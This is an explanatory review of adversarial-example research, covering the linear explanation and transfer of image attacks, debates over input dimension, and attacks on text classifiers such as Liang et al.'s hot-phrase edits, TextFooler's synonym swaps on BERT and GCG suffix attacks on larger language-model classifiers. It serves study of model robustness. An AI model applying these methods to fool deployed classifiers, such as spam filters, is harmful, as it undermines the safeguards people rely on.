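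Linear scores should also be extreme for inputs that resemble no class. To test this, Goodfellow et al. fed 10,000 images of random noise to the MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax classifier made it on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

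### Why different models make the same mistake

Unlike Szegedy and colleagues' pocket hypothesis, the linear view offers a reason why an attack on one model often fools another. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it leads to, the attacker only needs a direction that has a positive dot product with the second model's gradient, and a large enough ε. Two models trained on the same task should have similar gradients, because both have learned weights that work on new images. Goodfellow and colleagues also guessed that all such networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, the networks should also give the same wrong label.

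The researchers made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network, kept those it misclassified, and tested a softmax classifier and an RBF network on them. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in 54.6% of cases, and the RBF network did so in 16.0%. These figures depend heavily on how often each model errs. Counting only the digits that the second model also misclassified, its label matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time for softmax and 54.3% for RBF. The attack on maxout therefore fooled the softmax classifier about 65% of the time (54.6/84.6) and the RBF network about 29% (16.0/54.3).

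The agreement of 84.6% is high for a task with nine possible wrong answers. But some digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy to confuse, so two unrelated classifiers would also agree more often than one time in nine. The 54.3% for the RBF network gives a rough idea of how much very different models can agree, although the researchers thought this network was itself partly linear. They concluded only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer. The test also doesn't show what the shared direction contains. Ilyas and colleagues later proposed that it consists of real patterns in the data, an idea discussed in a later section.

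### Does high dimension make a linear model fragile?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the argument covers only the change in the score, not the score itself. The attack adds εmn, which grows with n, but w · x is also a sum of n terms. If w · x grows at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack. The smallest ε that changes the label is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, and the number of pixels alone doesn't determine that ratio.

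To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first on the usual 28-by-28 images and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of the digits, an attacker needed a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and about 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was almost the same, 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

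They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker who starts from an image in the black class must turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and by then a person can't tell which class it belongs to either. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

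Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise from the tilt of the classifier's boundary. Real images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and very little in others. A classifier can therefore put a large weight on a low-variance direction with little effect on its answers for ordinary images. The boundary then runs very close to the data and almost parallel to it, so a short step across it changes the label. In one of their examples, the variance in such a direction is a millionth of the variance in the main one. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so accuracy on a test set would barely change.

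Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. For 3s and 7s, the angle depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. With a strong penalty, the angle was 5% of a right angle, and the perturbation looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With a weak penalty, it was 92%, and the perturbation was fainter and looked like random noise, much as it does for deep networks on photographs. They therefore suspected that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting, but they had tested only linear models. Even for linear models, they found no easy solution. When they rescaled each pixel before training, a common step, the test error fell to 1.2% but the angle rose to 95%, even though they had chosen the penalty that gave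 the best accuracy.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defended a corrected version of the dimension argument. Before training, engineers usually set a network's weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, n, to keep the scores at a steady size. The mean absolute weight m then shrinks as 1/√n, so the shift εmn grows as √n rather than n, while the typical score stays the same. This answers Tanay and Griffin's objection for random weights, where most of the terms in w · x cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √n growth holds for a wide class of untrained networks, almost regardless of their design.

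They also ran experiments on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate convolutional network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the L1 norm of the gradient grew roughly as √n and the networks became easier to fool. Copying pixels adds no information, so a network could in principle be just as robust at every size, as the linear classifiers for 3s and 7s were, but training alone evidently doesn't find that solution. With stronger adversarial training, the effect of size weakened and eventually disappeared, though the networks lost some accuracy. The two results are compatible because high dimension doesn't force a classifier to be fragile, even though networks become more fragile as dimension grows unless something in their training prevents it.

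In the same study, networks trained on one-step attacks, on many-step attacks, or with a direct penalty on the gradient all had about the same balance of accuracy and robustness. This suggests that the first-order approximation captures most of the problem. But the attacks could change pixel values by at most 0.5% of their range, less than a sixth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and almost any smooth function is approximately linear on a small enough scale.

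Larger images were also easier to attack in recent experiments with real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank three sets of high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks on them. One ResNet-50 removed noise from its inputs before classifying vegetable seeds. The typical change needed to fool it on 90% of images nearly halved, from about 2.1 brightness levels at the smallest size to 1.1 at the largest, but √n grew more than sixfold over the same range.

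Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples result from high-dimensional space itself. Several theorems show that every classifier must have adversarial examples if each class is spread smoothly enough over the space of images. The researchers estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With their estimates, one of the best-known theorems gives a minimum probability of attack below zero, which is uninformative. They leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

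Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead measured the regions that networks assign to each class. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it saw a given class, such as "cat", and repeated this many times. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of a single class varied in about 10 to 20. They argue that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, every other image must lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove that one causes the other. Their simplified model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, predicts much less fragility than is observed. In that model, a random image lies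 at a distance of about 7 from a full-dimensional region, four times the length of the largest change allowed under the usual limit of 8/255.

### Networks against the best possible classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues compared deliberate changes with random ones. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that this comparison can't explain why networks are so fragile, because every classifier, even the best possible one, does worse on deliberate changes than on random ones. They instead compare the smallest change that fools a network with the smallest change that fools an optimal classifier on the same data.

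The simplest theorem from Gao and colleagues uses d labeled examples, each with a different label and made up of d random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1. The optimal classifier gives an input the label of the nearest example. Any two examples are almost certainly at least about √(2d) apart, so an attacker must move an example at least about half that distance to change its label, or about 39 for d = 3,072. The theorem compares this classifier with a linear network that fits the examples exactly, scoring 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. A change of constant length fools this network, however large d is, and by their formula that length is typically no more than about 3. The network's robustness is therefore on the order of 1/√d of the best possible.

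To give a score of 0 to the d − 1 examples of other classes, the weights for a class must be perpendicular to all of them, and in d dimensions only one direction is perpendicular to them all. The network's score for that class therefore depends only on an example's component in that direction. The example has a length of about √d, but this component is typically about 1, so a small change can erase it. The researchers call this feature compression. The optimal classifier uses all d components, and an attacker has to overcome them together.

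This separates two effects that the original dimension argument combined. The researchers estimate that the optimal classifier withstands random noise of a size proportional to d and deliberate changes proportional to √d, while the network withstands random noise proportional to √d and deliberate changes of constant size. The gap between random and deliberate changes is a factor of √d in both cases, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with the network. The network's particular weakness is that it withstands changes of either kind that are smaller by another factor of √d than those the optimal classifier withstands, because of the input direction it relies on.

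The proof depends on strong assumptions: random data, L2 distance, a linear network and an exact fit to the scores. Another theorem allows 2^d examples in two classes, but the network is still linear. For nonlinear networks, the researchers assume the first-order approximation holds over a small neighbourhood, and get the full factor only if the gradients point in random directions relative to the difference between the classes. More generally, they predict that a network's relative robustness depends on the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the direction to the nearest example of another class. This is close to Tanay and Griffin's tilt, although the two groups derived it differently.

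The tests on real images used few examples. For MNIST, the researchers took five 7s and erased enough of the top stroke of each to turn it into a 1. They took half the distance between the two images as the size of change that would mislead a person. The attack needed between 25% and 82% of that. The predictions were close for four digits, but for the fifth the prediction was 35% and the actual figure was 82%. All five actual figures are far above 1/√784, or about 4%, so the worst case in the theorem is not typical of this network. For ImageNet, the researchers altered four photographs of English springer spaniels until a network labelled them Afghan hounds. The attack needed 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound photograph, and the predictions were 3% to 8%.

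Half the distance between two photographs is also a doubtful measure of the best possible robustness. It would be the limit for a classifier that gives each photograph the label of the nearest image in pixel space, but such a classifier performs poorly on photographs, because two pictures of the same breed can differ in almost every pixel. The researchers list more general data, network designs and training methods as future work. In a statement from the University of Iowa (2026), Lu nevertheless presents the fragility of trained networks as a mathematical consequence of feature compression, and not just a result of fragile patterns in the training data.

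## Liang et al. 2017: fooling text classifiers with inserted, altered and removed words

Most early research on attacking neural networks dealt with images or audio. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, showed that neural text classifiers are vulnerable too. They used the input gradient to find the words that matter most to the classifier, and then edited the text by hand. In the published version (2018), they also required the altered text to serve its original purpose, so a spam message, for example, must still advertise the product.

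### Why a gradient step ruins a sentence

Liang and colleagues first tried FGSM on a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, which a network had correctly labelled "Means of Transportation". The attack changed the label to "Company", but it also replaced spaces with letters, producing strings such as "motorcyclecmanufacturedabyaSuzuki".

The way the network encodes text probably explains this. The network, from Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), encodes a space as a vector of zeros and other characters as one-hot vectors. FGSM either adds ε to each entry or subtracts ε from it. As long as ε is below 0.5, the 1 that marks a letter remains the largest entry in its vector, so the letter stays the same when software converts the vector back into text. The vector for a space has no 1, so the entries that FGSM raises tie for the largest.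 If the software picks the first of them, most spaces should become an a, b or c, as most did in the motorcycle text.

The researchers then tried changing only the few characters with the largest gradients. This gave "purboce matorcycle", which a person can decipher but will notice.

### The two target networks

The network that labelled the motorcycle text takes up to 1,014 characters and has six convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters along the text, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values in its window. The network was trained on data from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, had taken titles and short abstracts from 14 DBpedia classes, such as Company, Building and Film, with 40,000 training texts and 5,000 test texts per class. Their networks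 classified 98.0% to 98.4% of the test texts correctly.

In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a linear classifier that only counts phrases of up to five words had an error of 1.31% on this task, slightly lower than the 1.55% to 1.98% of the character-level networks. Knowing which phrases occur in a text is therefore almost enough to classify it, and learning more than that would barely reduce a network's error during training.

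The other target model takes whole words as input. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) represented each word by a vector of 300 numbers and used a single convolutional layer with filters that span three to five words. Max-pooling then keeps only the highest value each filter produces anywhere in the text, and a final layer turns these values into class probabilities. Kim's best versions correctly classified about 81% of film reviews and 85% of product reviews as positive or negative. Liang and colleagues attacked models trained on both sets of reviews and on MPQA, a set of short opinion texts.

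### From gradients to hot phrases

To attack the character-level network, Liang and colleagues computed the input gradient for every training text and picked the 50 characters with the largest gradient entries, ignoring the sign. They called these hot characters. A word with at least three of them is a hot word, and adjacent hot words form a hot phrase. A hot word without a hot neighbour counts as a phrase by itself. For the word-level network, they looked directly for the word vectors with the largest gradient entries.

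The researchers then counted the hot phrases in all the training texts of each class and called the most frequent ones the class's Hot Training Phrases. For Building, the top five were "historic" (7,279 times), "building" (4,954), "church" (3,978), "Register" (3,418) and "located" (2,604). "Historic" was hot in up to 18% of the class's 40,000 texts. "Register" probably comes from the National Register of Historic Places, the US list of protected sites. Building's Hot Training Phrases also include "is", which is too short to contain three hot characters, so the researchers must have made some exceptions to their rule.

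Applying the same analysis to a single text identifies its Hot Sample Phrases, the parts that matter most to its current label. To get a text classified as Building, an attacker inserts Hot Training Phrases of that class and uses the text's Hot Sample Phrases to decide where to insert, alter or remove words.

### Three ways to edit a text

The simplest insertion was a single word. The network labelled a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange as Company with 99.7% confidence. When Liang and colleagues inserted "historic" before "principal stock exchange", the label changed to Building with 88.6% confidence.

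Often one word isn't enough, and several hot phrases scattered through a text would look odd. The researchers therefore borrowed from natural-language watermarking, which hides a mark of ownership in a text without visibly changing its meaning. They packed several hot phrases into a remark that a reader could skip. In a text about a Korean pop record, they described the record label as "an entertainment company founded in 1996", which changed the network's answer from Album to Company. When they found no suitable fact, they invented one. In a description of a light aircraft, they wrote that it had appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe, which changed the answer from Means of Transportation to Film. They avoided inventions that a reader could disprove by searching the internet.

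To modify a hot phrase, the researchers either replaced a word with a common misspelling of it or swapped a letter for a similar-looking character, such as "l" for the digit 1. When they changed "film" to "flim" in a text about a 1939 comedy, the network's classification went from Film, with 99.6% confidence, to Company, with 99.0% confidence.

The gradients predicted the direction of this change. Swapping "i" and "l" sets two input entries from 1 to 0 and two others from 0 to 1. According to the published gradients, these four changes should lower the loss for Company by 4.6 + 1.7 + 3.5 + 7.6, or about 17.5, and raise the loss for Film by only 0.07. The second figure is small because softmax flattens the loss for a class that already has nearly all the probability. An attacker therefore learns more from the gradient for the target class. Both figures are first-order estimates, which are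 reliable only for small steps, and going from 0 to 1 is a large step, so the attacker still has to run the altered text through the network to see whether the label changes.

Removal alone was weaker, because the researchers could delete only words that the text didn't need. Removing "British" from "seven-part British television series" lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5%, but the label stayed the same. Removal worked better when combined with insertion and misspelling. For a text about parkways in Boston, a removal lowered the confidence in Building by 27.3 percentage points, inserting an invented sentence about aircraft exhibitions lowered it by 17.5, and misspelling a word as "Cast1e" lowered it by 10.1. No single change was enough to change the label, but the three together changed it to Means of Transportation.

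The same strategies worked on the word-level network:

| Original text | Change | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | "last summer" becomes "last boring summer" | Positive, 97.8% | Negative, 90.2% |
| Review of a music player | Added clause with "awesome" and "amazing" | Negative, 99.7% | Positive, 87.3% |
| Review of a music player | "different from" becomes "not" | Positive, 83.9% | Negative, 92.0% |
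| Text on world security | Removed phrase containing "promotion" | Objective, 87.8% | Subjective, 69.3% |

### Why one word can be enough

A reader of the film review in the table can see that "boring" describes the previous summer and not the film. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied the same kind of network and showed why such a word can still decide the label. If u_i is the vector for the i-th window of words and f_j is a filter, max-pooling passes on only

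p_j = max(0, max_i u_i · f_j)

The final layer receives only one number per filter, the score of the highest-scoring window. An inserted word can therefore change that number by producing a single window that scores higher than the existing ones. Text outside that window doesn't dilute the effect on the filter, however long the review is.

Many of the windows that survive max-pooling don't matter either. Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter and discarded every surviving value below it. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values, and the accuracy rose slightly. So the network's decision depended on fairly few phrases.

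They also looked for the phrases that activate each filter most strongly. In a network trained on reviews of electronics, the highest-scoring phrase in real text scored on average 30% lower than the highest-scoring possible combination of words. One filter gave "poorly designed junk" a score of 7.31, but would give "poorly displaying landfill" 10.28. Training never penalised the network for such scores, because nobody writes such phrases. An attacker who doesn't need to write natural English could therefore activate the filters more strongly than any real review does.

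This explanation applies less directly to the character-level network, which pools values only over short stretches of text and passes the results through several more layers.

### Blanking out one word at a time

An attacker without access to the gradients can find hot phrases by occlusion, which means hiding part of the input and recording how the output changes. Liang and colleagues replaced each word in turn with spaces of the same total length, to keep the rest of the text in place. A text of 70 words takes 70 queries. In the text about the British television series, hiding "television" lowered the network's confidence in Film by 42.2 percentage points, and hiding "British" lowered it by 26.9. Hiding the first word, "Edward", raised it from 95.5% to 98.2%, so that word had counted slightly against the label. Ranking words by gradient size doesn't separate words that support the label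 from words that count against it, because it ignores the sign.

To build the phrase lists, the researchers ran the same test on the training texts and took the most influential word from each. About 80% of these Hot Training Phrases matched those from the gradients. For product reviews, the two lists shared seven of the top ten positive words and eight of the top ten negative ones. Some useful words came from only one method, including "disappointed" and "terrible" in the product reviews (gradients) and "beautiful" and "charming" in the film reviews (occlusion).

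This version of the attack still needs the training texts and the network's confidence for every query, and many real attackers have neither. Liang et al. suggested attacking a substitute model and relying on the adversarial texts to transfer to the target, but they didn't test this.

Liang et al. took the idea of occlusion from fuzzing, which finds software bugs by feeding a program malformed inputs. But Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had already used nearly the same measurement to explain a classifier's decisions. They erased one word at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. They also looked for words whose removal improved the prediction, to find the causes of mistakes. One such word was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. Another common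 cause was a word such as "shame" that described the film's story rather than the reviewer's opinion, much like "boring" in "last boring summer".

Li and colleagues distinguished their method from adversarial examples, which they thought expose a model's flaws but usually don't help explain its decisions. Liang and colleagues used the same measurement to explain a classifier's decisions and to attack it, which suggests that explanations and adversarial examples are more closely related than Li and colleagues thought.

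### Twenty-six texts and 23 readers

Liang and colleagues tested whether they could make the classifier assign a text to any class they chose. They picked one Means of Transportation text from DBpedia at random and altered it once for each of the 13 other classes. They then picked one text at random from each of those 13 classes and altered it to be classified as a single other class. All 26 attempts succeeded. On average, they used 2.5 inserted hot phrases, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals. The network's average confidence was 98.1% in the original label before the changes and 84.7% in the new label after them.

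Moving the vehicle text to a prescribed class took more than five changes on average. Moving it to Artist took nine, and the classifier's final confidence was only 68.2%. The other 13 texts needed an average of about two and a half changes. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the target classes for those texts, and they may have picked easy ones.

The researchers then gave 23 students at their university 20 texts each, half of them altered, and asked them to classify each text and mark any place that looked tampered with. The students classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts correctly, a difference of one or two answers in 230. They marked 240 places, but only 12 were actual changes. The altered texts contained 594 changes, counting each once for every student who saw it, so the students found 2% of them.

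The classification result is good evidence that the altered texts kept their correct labels. The detection result is harder to interpret. The students raised 228 false alarms, so plenty in the unaltered passages evidently looked just as suspicious to them, which isn't surprising for film reviews and short encyclopedia entries. The paper also doesn't report how well the students read English, which would affect their chances of noticing a misspelling like "flim".

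An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. The light aircraft is still an aircraft after the invented film role is added, so the text meets the usual definition of an adversarial example, but it now contains a false statement. That wouldn't bother a spammer, but it would matter to someone who wants to pass on accurate information. In the music player review, the added clause describes what some listeners "might think" of the design, so the reviewer's own verdict stays negative, but the review becomes a little kinder.

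The evaluation's main weakness is that it gives no success rate. The DBpedia test set has 70,000 texts, and the researchers attacked a handful of them by hand, spending about 15 minutes on each adversarial example. They set no limit on the number of edits, so they could continue until the label changed. The 26 successes show that adversarial examples exist for every class, but not what share of texts an attacker could alter within a fixed budget. Finding the Hot Training Phrases for all 14 classes also took 116 hours of computation with gradients and 107 hours with occlusion, although an attacker has to do this only once. Later attacks on text automated the editing, which let researchers measure success rates, though they dispute how often the edited texts keep their original meaning.

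### The phrase lists as an explanation

A developer could use the list for Building without attacking anything. It shows that the network relies heavily on "historic", a word that fits a stock exchange or a battle as well as a church. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the word does predict the class in DBpedia. The developer could then add texts about historic companies to the training data, or at least expect mistakes on them.

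Attackers can also use such explanations. According to *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, many text attacks use interpretability tools to find which words to change. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes an automated method similar to the hot-phrase method. An attribution method scores the words of each class across the training set, and the language model GPT-4o then adds keywords from a wrong class to the test texts or replaces existing words with them.

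The lists don't fully explain the classifier's output, however. The gradient-based list for positive product reviews includes "not", which also tops the negative list. A large gradient shows that the output is sensitive to a word, but not which label the word supports. Liang and colleagues suggested layer-wise relevance propagation as a possible replacement for the gradients, because this attribution method separates evidence for a label from evidence against it.

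A gradient can also identify the wrong words. To test this, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added training texts in which made-up words determined the label, and confirmed that the trained models relied on those words. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked the made-up words highest. For BERT, a widely used language model, ranking words by the Euclidean length of their gradient found at least 99% of the made-up words in seven of nine experiments. For the LSTM, an older type of network, the same method found only about half of them in most experiments. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length reduced the figure for BERT to between 34% and 46%. Bastings and colleagues didn't test convolutional networks or Liang and colleagues' rule, so the quality of the hot-phrase lists remains uncertain.

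The attack itself provides a partial check. If inserting "historic" changes a text's predicted class to Building, the network's output depends on the word, at least in that text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this kind of test. A language model proposes surface patterns that might predict a label, and statistical tests discard those that don't. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove each remaining pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's confidence changes.

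They applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that predicted the label in the training data, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. Sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were far more likely to be labelled "contradiction" in the data, but removing this pattern had no clear effect on either model. A list of phrases chosen only for occurring often in a class would have included it and misled the developer. Hot phrases are less prone to this error because they include only phrases to which the network's output is sensitive.

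Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 word patterns in film reviews, and none passed their test for a cue that BERT relied on. This need not conflict with the success of "boring", because the two experiments made different changes. Liang and colleagues added a word that pointed to the opposite opinion, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava's rewritten reviews had to keep their meaning. Those reviews presumably still expressed the same opinion in other words, which the classifier could use instead.

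Even an accurate list of the words that matter doesn't show how the network turns them into a decision. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for this mechanism in language models. They used actors' names in film reviews as cues with a known effect on the label. They traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that pass information from one word's position to another's. These heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. They could detect the misleading words by tracing such early decisions back to the input, and could reduce the names' effect by switching off the heads responsible, while leaving the names in the text.

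## TextFooler 2019: automatic synonym attacks on BERT and later text classifiers

Liang and colleagues had to edit each text by hand. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that automated the work. Its main target was BERT, then one of the best text classifiers available, which had learned general patterns of English from a large body of text before it was trained to classify. TextFooler is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's label and confidence.

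### One review, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, an LSTM classifier correctly labelled this sentence from a film review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

TextFooler first ranks the 12 words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in "negative" falls, much as in Liang and colleagues' occlusion test. If the deletion changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label. For example, if deleting a word lowers the confidence in "negative" from 0.9 to 0.7, the word scores 0.2. If the confidence fell to 0.4 instead, the label would change to "positive", whose confidence would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and the word would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The program then drops very common words such as "the" and "in" from the ranking, because replacing them tends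 to ruin the grammar. This leaves eight words.

TextFooler takes these words in order of importance and looks for substitutes. For each one, it starts with up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's vector. (Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way.) Ordinary word vectors would suggest some bad substitutes. In word2vec, for example, "better" is close to "worst" because they occur in similar sentences. Jin and colleagues therefore used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart.

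TextFooler then discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original sentence using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that represents a whole sentence as one vector. It discards candidates that change this vector too much.

The program then submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any version changes the label, the program picks the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the classifier's confidence most and goes on to the next word. In the example, it replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the LSTM labelled the result positive. A reader would still recognize it as a negative review, although "engineered" is a milder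 criticism than "contrived".

### BERT before and after the attack

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
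| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack typically changed about three words in a film-review sentence and 13 in a full review. Older networks did even worse. On the full reviews, the accuracy of a convolutional network of Kim's design fell from 89.2% to 0% when the attack changed only 3.5% of the words.

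The ranking step is very important to the attack's success. When the researchers replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film-review sentences and 80.8% of the news items correctly. Deleting words one at a time therefore finds words that BERT's decision depends on.

Jin and colleagues also tested transfer and found it weak for film reviews. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, about the same as its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Reviews made to fool BERT transferred somewhat better, but the other two networks still classified about 85% of them correctly.

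Two native English speakers judged 100 of the film-review sentences altered to fool the LSTM. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. They rated the altered sentences' grammar 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. The average similarity score was 0.91, where 1 means "similar", 0.5 "ambiguous" and 0 "dissimilar". For BERT, the researchers collected ratings only on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where agreement was 85% and average similarity was 0.86.

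Other automatic attacks rely partly or wholly on misspellings. DeepWordBug (2018) changes characters in important words so that the model no longer recognises them but a reader can easily guess the originals. TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tries five changes to each important word, from inserting a space to substituting a similar word, and keeps the most damaging one. It fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services on every IMDB review tested.

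### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that many of these texts don't keep their meaning. They thought people asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes just because few words differ, so they asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier synonym attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), averaged 2.70.

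In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also consider the new wording negative.

The grammar was often poor too. For 50% of TextFooler's texts, an automatic checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 texts from the two attacks, cases of this error rose from 20 to 294. Judges who saw a mix of original and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

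Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but made its filters stricter. They added the grammar checker and raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, values they had chosen with the help of human judges. The table compares the two versions' attacks on BERT. The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack caused BERT to misclassify.

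| | Film-review sentences | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), original filters | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), strict filters | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Success rate, original filters | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Success rate, strict filters | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

Most of the drop came from the word filter, because TextFooler had succeeded mainly by using loose synonyms. Removing the filter raised the success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

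BERT's accuracy under attack on these sentences is therefore either 11.5% or about 77%, depending on the filters. The first figure is too low because it counts cases like the motorbike as BERT's mistakes. The second is probably too high because the strict filters also exclude texts with a small shift in meaning or a grammar mistake that doesn't change the correct label. Some attacks that pass the strict filters still fool BERT. It correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

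Later studies mostly supported the critics. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution methods and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning of the text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) had 378 people judge more than 3,000 texts, including originals and texts altered by nine attack methods. They recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as altered by a computer and identified 52% of the altered words. Readers in Liang and colleagues' study had found only 2% of the changes made by hand. These two studies used different texts and questions, but the gap suggests that automation made the attacks faster but also easier to notice.

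### Does a larger model help?

BERT has about 110 million weights, and later language models have billions. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether size alone makes a text classifier harder to fool. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models into classifiers by training each on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam emails and judging IMDB reviews.

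Their main attack leaves the original text unchanged and adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end. It chooses them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient to propose many single-token replacements, tries them out, keeps the best and repeats. In a typical result, a work email is followed by gibberish such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched", which a reader would notice immediately. Because the attack replaces none of the original words, it avoids the distortion that synonyms can cause, and the researchers checked a sample by hand to confirm that the correct labels hadn't changed.

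On IMDB, ten rounds of the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam. Accuracy on ordinary emails did not predict these differences, because even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of them correctly, and the largest 99%.

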